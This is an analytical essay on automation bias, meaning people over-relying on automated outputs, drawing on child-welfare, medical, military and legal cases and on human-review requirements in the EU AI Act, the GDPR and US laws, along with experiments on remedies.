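Wrong advice in real cases is valuable to researchers, who can't ethically create it. A software fault produced such advice in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the staff of a hotline for child abuse and neglect decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the children were to come to harm. The highest-risk cases also had the label "mandatory", which meant that a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault caused the software to calculate some of the scores from incorrect data.

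De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The tool clearly affected decisions. Before it, screeners investigated 58% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

Screeners often noticed when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. If a case should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The fault seems to have caused few omission errors, although screeners had many opportunities to make them.

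Screeners did less well when the system exaggerated the risk. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake, so they resisted wrong labels only slightly more often than labels in general. Before the tool existed, they had investigated about 57% of the truly highest-risk cases. Without the label, they would presumably have investigated these less serious cases less often, so the label probably led to some unnecessary investigations.

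The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this. A screener who thinks the label is wrong may still send an investigator, because otherwise she would have to spend time arguing with a supervisor and answer for the decision if a child came to harm. But approval can't be the whole explanation, because screeners were no better at correcting scores that were too high below the mandatory level, where they didn't need permission. They may have thought it safer to visit a family unnecessarily than to leave a child in danger.

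De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that in this kind of work "trust and adherence are not one and the same". A screener may accept that a family's long-term risk is high and still decide not to investigate, because another investigator visited last week. A screener may also follow a score without trusting it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny's screeners said they considered the tool unreliable. They knew so little about how it worked that they made a group game of figuring it out. If the screeners who changed their decisions after 2016 felt the same way, they were relying on a system they didn't much trust, but the two studies may not have covered the same people or years.

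The screeners' scepticism seems to have been useful. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* that the tool alone would have treated Black and white children more differently than the screeners did.

Allegheny's screeners had some advantages that other reviewers lack. They could look up a family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong, and they had learned the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who have only worked with a score would do as well.

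Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in another agency, in a randomised trial of 4,681 reported families. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could look up a score for the risk that a child would end up in foster care, but they did not have to consult it or act on it.

The teams consulted the algorithm's score in at least 73% of decisions. When they had access to a family's score, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores, but they directed investigations towards children more likely to come to harm for reasons the score didn't capture. Their notes suggest that seeing the score led them to pay more attention to recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the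 algorithm mechanically would have produced worse results.

Frequent use of a system is therefore a poor sign of overreliance. The score in the trial was voluntary and the label in Allegheny was mandatory, but the two agencies differed in many other ways, so this difference may not explain the trial's good result or the errors in Allegheny. In the trial, for example, several people discussed each case together, and a colleague may notice what a single screener would miss.

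### Explanations after the fact

Sometimes a person who followed a wrong output has to explain why. The court brief with six invented cases, which Ibrahim and colleagues use as an example of overreliance, led to a hearing in New York in 2023. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT for the research told the court he hadn't thought it could make cases up.

If that is true, it is a very clear example of overtrust, because he expected the program to be reliable in exactly the way it wasn't. But he was facing sanctions, and an honest misunderstanding sounds better than not bothering to look the cases up. His explanation also doesn't fully explain why he and a colleague stood by the cases after the other side reported that it couldn't find them. By then they had good reason to doubt the program. They may still have trusted it, or they may have found it hard to admit the mistake.

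Organisations can have similar motives. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. They attribute the prosecutions partly to automation bias and a belief in infallible systems, but they quote a researcher who called it a scandal about "the gross failure of management". Once an organisation has prosecuted hundreds of people on a system's evidence, it has strong reasons to defend the system whether or not its managers trust it.

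When the people involved can't or don't explain themselves, others have to infer what they were thinking. In the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, the British Tornado in Coco's example and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Coco describes the crew that shot down the Tornado as choosing to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues have a category for accidents that result from a user's own trust and experience, but they put the Patriot in a different one, for organisations whose training and procedures favour the system.

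These accounts suggest different remedies. If the operators thought too highly of the Patriot, the army should have told them more about the system's failures. If they were following procedures that told them to treat its classifications as correct, better information might have changed nothing, because their opinion of the system hardly affected what they did.

Hindsight makes overtrust look like the obvious explanation. Because we know that the Tornado was not a missile, we naturally think the crew should have doubted the system. If it had been a missile, the same decision on the same evidence would have looked like good discipline. Inquiries also examine only disasters, where even a crew that trusted the system exactly the right amount will look too trusting.

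People can also make the opposite error and wrongly override a system. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Patriot with Aegis, a US Navy combat system, and find that a bias *against* the automation caused harm in the Aegis case. An operator with a minute to decide can thus be judged to have trusted the system too much or too little, depending on what the object turns out to be.

Even writers who know about this problem can apply different standards to different incidents. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to list potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved some of its targets after only a few seconds. To the extent that the analysts had no time to check, Jovchevski and colleagues classify the resulting errors as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. This is reasonable, but the Patriot crew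 that shot down the Tornado also had little time to check, so by the same test their error may not have been automation bias.

Statements that people make before anything has gone wrong are better evidence of trust. Kahn and colleagues quote one from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tried out its Autopilot driving system in 2016. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," McNeill wrote in an email, attributing this to being immersed in emails and calls. The first fatal US crash involving Autopilot came a few weeks later, so hindsight can't have influenced the account. The email describes trust growing with experience and attention lapsing as a result, much as the overtrust explanation predicts. But McNeill added that this was "not a recommended use", and so evidently knew that the system still needed a driver watching the road.

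## Laws that require a human to review automated outputs

Many laws let an organisation use an automated system for important decisions as long as a person reviews its output. The drafters rarely explain why the reviewer might fail, but each requirement best suits a particular cause of automation bias. Telling reviewers about a system's weaknesses should help if they trust it too much, making them read the file if they take shortcuts, and giving them fewer cases if they have too much to attend to.

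In both Europe and the United States, human review can also exempt a system from certain rules, because a person makes the final decision. If that person just follows the system, the public has neither the protection of those rules nor the real review that was supposed to make them unnecessary.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and some medical devices. It distinguishes between a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider must enable human overseers to do, and *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The Act doesn't discuss the causes of automation bias, but each duty seems best suited to the cause beside it in this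 table:

| Provision | Duty | Cause it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a) | Provider enables overseers to understand what the system can and can't do | Overtrust |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Provider enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Overtrust, perhaps shortcuts |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Provider enables overseers to interpret the output correctly | Output that is hard to check |
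| Article 14(4)(d) | Provider enables overseers to disregard or override the output | Pressure to follow the system |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer chooses overseers with competence, training and authority, and supports them | Lack of skill, pressure, perhaps lack of time |

Article 14(4)(b) describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This definition describes behaviour and doesn't mention trust. It covers a caseworker who accepts a recommendation to save time as well as one who thinks the system is infallible. It might also cover the imaginary official who followed a more accurate aid whenever it disagreed with her, even though she had no better policy.

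Earlier in the legislative process, the European Parliament warned in an opinion that people may have such confidence in AI that they "trust it more than their own judgement" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The final Act has no such passage. Laux and Ruschemeier also found no explanation of why automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. As far as they know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

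Laux and Ruschemeier's own definition of automation bias changed in much the same way. In a preprint, they described it as the tendency to "overly and unjustifiably trust" a system's suggestions, but in the published article, people "overly accept" them. Both versions cite the 2012 review by Goddard and her co-authors. The later wording is better because it leaves the cause open. The rest of their argument works equally well with either wording, so it can't have depended much on the reference to trust.

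A duty to enable awareness of automation bias makes sense only if people who know about the bias can counteract it. An overseer who realises that she has been accepting a system's outputs too readily can check more of them, provided she has the time and knows what to look for. An overseer with three minutes per file may be fully aware of the bias and still have to accept most outputs unchecked. Whether awareness reduces errors in practice has to be tested in trials.

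Under Article 14(5), the deployer of a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would accept 30% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 9%. But they may well make the same mistakes, either because both overtrust the system or because the two faces look alike. In the worst case, the second reviewer would accept every false match that the first accepted, and the figure would stay at 30%. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

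### Later dates and draft standards

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for asylum decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or parts of products, covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The EU's main reasons were that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

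The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no amendments to the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but other changes affect human review. The Act will mostly not cover systems that were on the market before the relevant date, or new copies of the same models, unless their design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore install a diagnostic system in 2029 that these oversight rules don't cover, if the provider first sold that model in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

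The Commission can also limit Article 14 for regulated products where other EU law gives equal or better protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2027. The rules for medical AI may therefore change again before they take effect.

The EU has also weakened a more general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) will still require the people assigned to oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

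Harmonised standards will give providers more detailed instructions. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published an English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a separate draft on keeping logs, went out for comment in May.

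The oversight draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, together no more than a page long. Other clauses cover overload, how quickly people must react, and the independence of those who review biometric matches. Laux and Ruschemeier thought that testing each oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but expected standards bodies to be reluctant to require it because of the cost. The testing clause is therefore encouraging, although its usefulness depends largely on whom providers have to test. Testing a provider's own engineers would reveal little about how caseworkers perform near the end of a shift.

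### The provider's duty and the deployer's workload

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the overseers work for the deployer. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator, describes the same division, in which providers build the tools for oversight and deployers choose people to use them. Laux and Ruschemeier think this division is poorly suited to the psychology of automation bias. Tiredness, workload, training and accountability all affect the bias, but a provider controls few of these and mostly controls the interface and the instructions.

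They write that psychologists understand automation bias mainly, though not only, as a matter of attention. They cite Parasuraman and Manzey's article and the 2012 review by Goddard and her co-authors for this. Jovchevski and colleagues use the same two works to support the overtrust explanation.

Why reviewers fail affects who should have the duty. If they fail mainly because they overtrust the system, the provider is a sensible choice, since it usually knows best how often and in which cases the system is wrong. If they fail mainly because they have too many files, a duty on the provider will do little, because the deployer decides how many files each person gets.

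Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading the two articles together. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence, training and support. They argue that this should include help in dealing with automation bias, since the risk is serious enough to be named in the Act. A deployer would then have to enable overseers to be aware of the bias as far as it controls the causes. This is plausible, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures. A deployer could cite this freedom if a regulator objected to its caseloads.

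Article 14 may offer another way to limit reviewers' workload. It allows the provider to specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and deployers must use the system according to its instructions. A provider could therefore state that nobody should review more than 40 cases a day. But providers have a commercial reason not to set a limit, because customers often buy such systems to save staff time and may prefer a competitor without one.

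*Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) makes a related criticism, that the Act lacks provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. The second omission matters if reviewers become less attentive or less skilled after years of using a system.

Laux and Ruschemeier worry that some providers will treat their duty to raise awareness as a matter of just telling overseers that automation bias exists. Others may design their systems to encourage overseers to reject outputs, for example by presenting them as doubtful, because the Act warns only against following the system too much.

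The second approach can lead to more wrong decisions. The official in the earlier example followed her aid whenever they disagreed, and so got 90 of 100 applications right but gave up eight correct answers of her own. Suppose a warning leads her to reject the aid's advice in a random half of those disagreements. She then gives up only four correct answers, so her automation bias seems to have halved, but she gets only 85 applications right.

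Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators might accept this drawback, since doing so leaves people with the power to decide. This position is coherent, but it means the duty is partly meant to protect human autonomy, and fewer automation bias errors won't necessarily mean better decisions.

### Proving that a reviewer was biased

A provider that violates Article 14 can face a substantial fine, so regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as a violation. A provider could argue that it only had to make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, and that their employer was responsible for what they actually knew. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. In their view, if automation bias occurs, that could itself be evidence that the provider or the deployer failed in its duty.

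Someone would then have to prove that the bias occurred, and they point out that a single decision will rarely be enough. Suppose that careful reviewers accept 10% of wrong outputs, biased reviewers accept 50%, and one reviewer in five is biased. If a reviewer accepted one wrong output, the chance that she is biased rises from 20% to 56%. If she accepted three out of three, it rises to 97%. These figures assume that the errors were equally easy to spot, which a court would seldom know. The figures also wouldn't show whether she trusted the system too much, took shortcuts or had no time.

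Laux and Ruschemeier consider re-running the review as an experiment, but expect this to cost too much in most cases. They think standardised tests might eventually help, but are cautious because psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, which measures unconscious associations with social groups, predicts behaviour. For now, they think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what a provider told the overseers or use time stamps to see how long each decision took.

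A regulator that relies on time stamps will detect reviewers who didn't read the file more easily than reviewers who overtrusted the system. If a reviewer approved a 30-page file after four seconds, she can't have read it. If she spent 20 minutes on it and then followed a wrong recommendation, the regulator can't tell from the log whether she overtrusted the system or reached the same conclusion on her own.

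Regulators have similar problems before anything goes wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether oversight is effective, including whether overseers are aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. It adds that several countries outside the EU, including Argentina and South Africa, already have looser rules on involving people in AI-driven decisions.

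It can also be hard to say whether the output was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. A provider promises that its system will select candidates from every group at a rate at least 80% of that for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's standard. An overseer might still consider it fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on such a threshold.

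The overseer would have a good reason to accept the result. With seven places and ten applicants of each sex, four and three is the most even split possible, so no selection could have met the standard. But she might look biased in the records for accepting it, even though she understood the numbers better than the provider did.

Automation bias is even harder to identify in courts because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, the only way to assess the outcome of one legal procedure is through another. If a judge follows an AI's analysis and an appeal court disagrees, the disagreement does not show that the judge deferred to the AI.

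### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the article by having an employee sign each decision. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is unclear how much that employee has to do, and that outsiders can rarely prove that a human really decided.

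In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder to exploit. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

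The court wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know, but could say it had decided nothing. Laux and Ruschemeier emphasise that the score can count as the decision even if the bank employee has real power to depart from it, as long as the outcome depends on the score in practice.

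This test concerns whether employees rely on the score, whatever their reason. They may follow it because they overtrust it, because it saves time, or because the bank has told them to refuse everyone below a certain number. Employees following that instruction might be unbiased and trust the score as much as it deserves, but the score would still count as the decision under the test.

The test is also harder to apply than the SCHUFA case suggests, because a bank's decisions can agree with a score without depending on it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them after looking only at their income and debts, the score changed five decisions. If they would have refused only 40, it changed 55. A court couldn't distinguish these two cases from the refusal rate alone, although the bank's written policy might show which one applied.

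After the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 can cover a score that nominally supports a decision but in practice determines it. It still doesn't cover a score that an employee weighs against other evidence. The University of Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem* (2024), the page of a research project led by Ruschemeier, is therefore too broad when it states that Article 22 "explicitly does not cover decision-support systems".

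Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 22. A bank could choose competent staff, train them and warn them about automation bias, but if they kept refusing nearly everyone with a low score, the score could still count as the decision.

One exemption in the AI Act sets a weaker test for human review. A system with a use on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if, among other things, it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". The provider judges this itself before selling the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system whatever its purpose, and that its overseers lose the protection of Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. They propose requiring providers to consider automation bias before claiming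 the exemption. The Digital Omnibus keeps the exemption and simplifies registration for these systems, but authorities can still ask for the provider's assessment.

### Software that doctors can check

The 21st Century Cures Act, an American statute from 2016, exempts some programs that support clinical decisions from regulation as medical devices by the Food and Drug Administration. To qualify, a program must make recommendations to health professionals and must not analyse medical images or signals, such as mammograms or electrocardiograms. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they aren't meant to rely primarily on it. A program that suggests a drug from a patient's records might qualify.

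The statute requires the software to make checking possible but requires nothing of the doctor. This would help most if doctors follow wrong advice because they can't see where it came from. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the students opened drug information in the scenario with false alarms, but most still obeyed the alarm. A good review requires the ability to check, but a program could meet the statute's requirement while its users made many commission errors.

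The FDA's 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, defines automation bias as a propensity to over-rely on an automated system's suggestion. The agency thought the bias was more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, or when a clinician has little time. The definition doesn't mention trust, and both conditions fit the shortcut and attention explanations at least as well as overtrust, because a list makes the clinician compare options and a deadline leaves less time to do so.

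The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. Developers therefore no longer need to add poor options just to make a list. But the doctor needs protection mainly when the software wrongly identifies one option as the only appropriate one, and she may then see no alternative that would prompt her to question it.

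### Clinicians who must decide on refusals

Some American states require a clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses to pay for care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

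Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal based on medical necessity and use independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including software and colleagues.

California's list of what a reviewer must consider mainly addresses shortcuts, because a reviewer who has to look at the patient's history can't just accept the output. Arizona's rule is closer to a ban on deferring to the software, whatever the reason. Neither law requires the reviewer to know how often the software is wrong, which would be the obvious remedy for overtrust. Neither specifies how long a review should take. A medical director with 300 refusals to review in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, including the time to open the record.

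A reviewer can also agree with an insurer's software without trusting it. A medical director, for example, works for the insurer, which saves money when she upholds a refusal, and her colleagues may notice if she approves far more care than they do. If she signs refusals for these reasons, she isn't overtrusting the software, so information about its accuracy wouldn't change her behaviour much.

Both laws mainly cover refusals, so insurers can automate approvals more freely. This focus makes sense for protecting patients, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without treatment, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. It also reduces the number of cases people must review, which should help if limited attention is the problem.

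### Who answers when a reviewer defers

If a doctor accepts a wrong output and it harms a patient, the doctor, the hospital and the software company may each blame the others. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) considers the division of responsibility legally unresolved. The AI Act doesn't settle it, because it sets duties for providers and deployers but doesn't directly set rules on liability. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

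A revised EU directive on product liability, which treats software as a product, will fill part of the gap for products sold from 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. The directive helps people sue a manufacturer, but it doesn't determine when a doctor should have noticed the defect.

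Corrêa and colleagues argue that human oversight makes it easier to hold someone liable, since an AI system can't be. This purpose can conflict with catching errors, because an organisation that only wants someone to blame can get a reviewer's signature without giving the reviewer the time and authority to find mistakes.

Negligence claims usually depend on whether the reviewer took reasonable care. If a reasonable doctor would have opened the record, a doctor who didn't because they sincerely believed that the software never made mistakes is in no better position than one who couldn't be bothered. Courts have been similarly strict with lawyers who file invented citations. This fits Jovchevski and colleagues' view that weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the contrary evidence, is a form of negligence.

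Strong bias is a harder case, because a doctor who reads the record, disagrees with the software and then defers to it hasn't failed to check. If she has good evidence that the software is more accurate than she is, a court might well find her decision reasonable even though it was wrong. She may also defer because she fears being held liable for overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right, much as Albright suggests that Kentucky judges followed official advice because it let them share the blame.

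A claimant also has to prove that the system's error made a difference, usually on the balance of probabilities. In the four studies that Goddard pooled, clinicians would probably have made roughly four in five of their wrong decisions even without the error. A patient who sued the software company with only these studies as evidence would therefore probably fail to prove causation.

Someone harmed by a commission error after a false alarm might win a case that someone harmed by an omission error after a missing alert would lose. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, false alarms accounted for nearly nine in ten of the commission errors that followed them, but missing alerts accounted for only 37% of the students' omission errors. A record of what the doctor thought before seeing the output would be much better evidence than these averages, but few systems require doctors to make one.

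The cause of automation bias matters more in criminal law. Coco asks whether a person who fails to correct a weapon system's mistake can be guilty of a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, most war crimes require intent and knowledge. Suppose a system labels a civilian lorry as a military vehicle and an operator attacks it. If she believed the label, she made a mistake of fact and probably lacked the necessary knowledge, even if she was careless not to check. If she recognised the lorry as civilian and attacked it anyway, she couldn't use the label as a defence.

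Overtrust is no excuse in an ordinary negligence claim, but it can be a defence to a charge of war crimes, and the defence is stronger the more the operator trusted the system. Coco defines automation bias as excessive trust, which makes the defence seem to apply more widely than it does. An operator might follow a system she doubts because she is under pressure to act quickly, and she could not then say that she believed it.

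Commanders face a stricter standard, because they can be responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But this applies only if someone under their command committed a crime. If the operator lacked the knowledge that the crime requires, the commander may not be criminally responsible either, even if civilians died because of a failure to check.

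## Attempts to reduce automation bias as a test of its cause

Trials of remedies can show whether making reviewers aware of automation bias, as the AI Act intends, reduces errors. They also provide some evidence about the cause, because correcting people's trust should prevent errors that come from overtrust, while getting people to check should prevent errors that come from not checking, even if their trust stays the same.

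Attempts to reduce automation bias give only indirect evidence of its cause, because a remedy can work without acting on that cause. Suppose a hospital's doctors follow wrong recommendations because they overtrust the software, and the hospital makes them write down their own diagnosis before they see the software's. Some may then notice a contradiction so obvious that they reject the recommendation despite their trust, and errors would fall even though overtrust had caused them. A warning that doesn't reduce errors is also ambiguous evidence, because it counts against the overtrust explanation only if it lowered trust, which few researchers have checked.

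### Warnings about errors

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had 93 people, mostly psychology students, act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants and participants chose the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' pages.

One group read a plain description of the dashboard. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third group read instead that data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

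| | Description only | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning got people to open more pages, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants. (For the second job, the significant difference was in how much they used transcripts of the applicants' answers to a chatbot.) The participants who read only the description already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, so there was little room for improvement.

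Both of the longer texts included an instruction to verify the dashboard's assessment, but only the one that mentioned errors had a significant effect. That fits the overtrust explanation, since news of errors should lower trust more than a reminder of the law, which shouldn't lower it at all. But Kupfer and colleagues compared each group only with the first group. Judging from their averages, a gap as large as the one between the warned and responsible groups on the first job would arise by chance about 8% of the time. They also didn't measure trust in the dashboard.

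Participants may also have opened pages without reading them carefully. According to the published averages, the warned group spent about 195 seconds on the applicants' pages for the first job, compared with 282 seconds for the group given the plain description. Warned participants still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. Two of the four questions behind this rating were about how thoroughly they had checked, so the higher rating may reflect effort more than overconfidence.

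Skitka tested something closer to the AI Act's duty in another of her NASA experiments, in which 144 students flew simulated flights, alone or in pairs. As in her other flight simulation, everyone knew that the monitoring aid was imperfect and that the instruments were fully reliable. Some students were told that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others were told that they had to. A third group was told that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and was taught what omission and commission errors are and how checking prevents them.

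The students who learned about these errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives. Those who only had to verify every directive followed 3.31, and those who could verify the directives but didn't have to followed 3.84. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. For half of the students, Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every directive, but this had no effect.

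Explaining automation bias therefore prevented about a third of the commission errors, which is the best evidence for the AI Act's approach. Whether the explanation worked by lowering trust is less clear. All three groups had the same information about how reliable the aid was, and the extra training told students about people's weaknesses rather than the aid's. It may have led them to trust the aid less, or just given them a reason to take seriously the instruction to check.

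The training had no effect on omission errors. If it had lowered students' trust in the aid, they would probably have watched the gauges more closely and missed fewer of the events that the aid missed. Limited attention could explain why they didn't. A directive tells a student when to look and at which gauge, so checking it takes a moment. To catch an event that the aid has missed, she has to keep watching all the gauges while she steers. But students made only 1.85 omission errors on average, so there were also fewer to prevent.

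People may learn more from seeing a system fail than from reading that it can. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments on process control in which participants encountered the system's errors during training and later relied on it less and checked it more. Encountering errors probably lowers trust, but it also gives people practice in checking and shows them that checking can catch errors. To separate these effects, researchers could give another group the same practice with a system that never fails.

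The AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still showed automation bias, so training doesn't fully prevent it. But there was no untrained group for comparison, so we don't know whether they would have done worse without the training.

### Changing opinions and explaining outputs

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tried to change radiologists' attitudes more directly. Radiologists watched a video about what AI can do for medical diagnosis, one about its pitfalls, or one that covered both, while a control group watched no video. All of them then assessed 15 pairs of mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts.

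Showing radiologists a video about medical AI in general made little difference, as Romeo and Conti's review notes, but the video may not have changed how much they trusted the particular software in the experiment. The experiment was also small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its 92 radiologists included those in a separate test of explanations, so the groups averaged at most about 15 members.

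In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave feedback on trust to participants who managed missions with uncrewed vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, the feedback was to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make participants' decisions more accurate.

This result is disappointing for both explanations, because the feedback was about trust but included an instruction to check. It resembles the failure of Skitka's "Verify" prompt, and suggests that telling people to check is a weak remedy. Tatasciore and Loft also varied how much information the system gave about the basis for its advice. More information made decisions faster and more accurate, and also raised trust. Trust and accuracy can therefore improve together, perhaps because people who understand a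 system better learn when to believe it. An organisation that tried to prevent errors by making staff distrust a system as much as possible would lose this benefit.

Other experiments have found less benefit from explanations. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations didn't reduce excessive reliance on the system and sometimes increased it, yet people finished faster and often made more accurate decisions. This is possible because a system is usually right more often than wrong. If an explanation leads people to accept 10% more of the advice, whether good or bad, both their accuracy and their automation bias can rise.

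Explanations can be persuasive even when the advice is wrong. *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared local explanations, which point to the parts of an image behind a diagnosis, with global ones, which describe how the AI reaches diagnoses in general. Euronews (2024) reports that physicians were surprisingly quick to trust the local explanations, even when the AI was wrong. A hurried physician may also accept advice quickly, so speed alone is uncertain evidence of trust. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, describes a randomised experiment in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations didn't fully undo the harm.

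A 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues produced the most encouraging result. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, and finally with AI and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers had made 30% of the AI's recommendations wrong by shifting them one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed 36.1% of the wrong recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the effect is smaller, a 44% reduction in the odds, which would lower a rate of 36% to about 24%.

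Something other than the explanations may have caused part of this improvement. The heatmaps always came last, on the radiologists' third reading of the same images, and no group did a third reading without them. The wrong recommendations were also artificial, but the heatmaps seem to have come from the unaltered AI. If the AI appears to recommend a suspicious category but the heatmap highlights very little, the mismatch is a useful clue that something is wrong. But when an AI makes a mistake of its own, its heatmap may well support the mistake.

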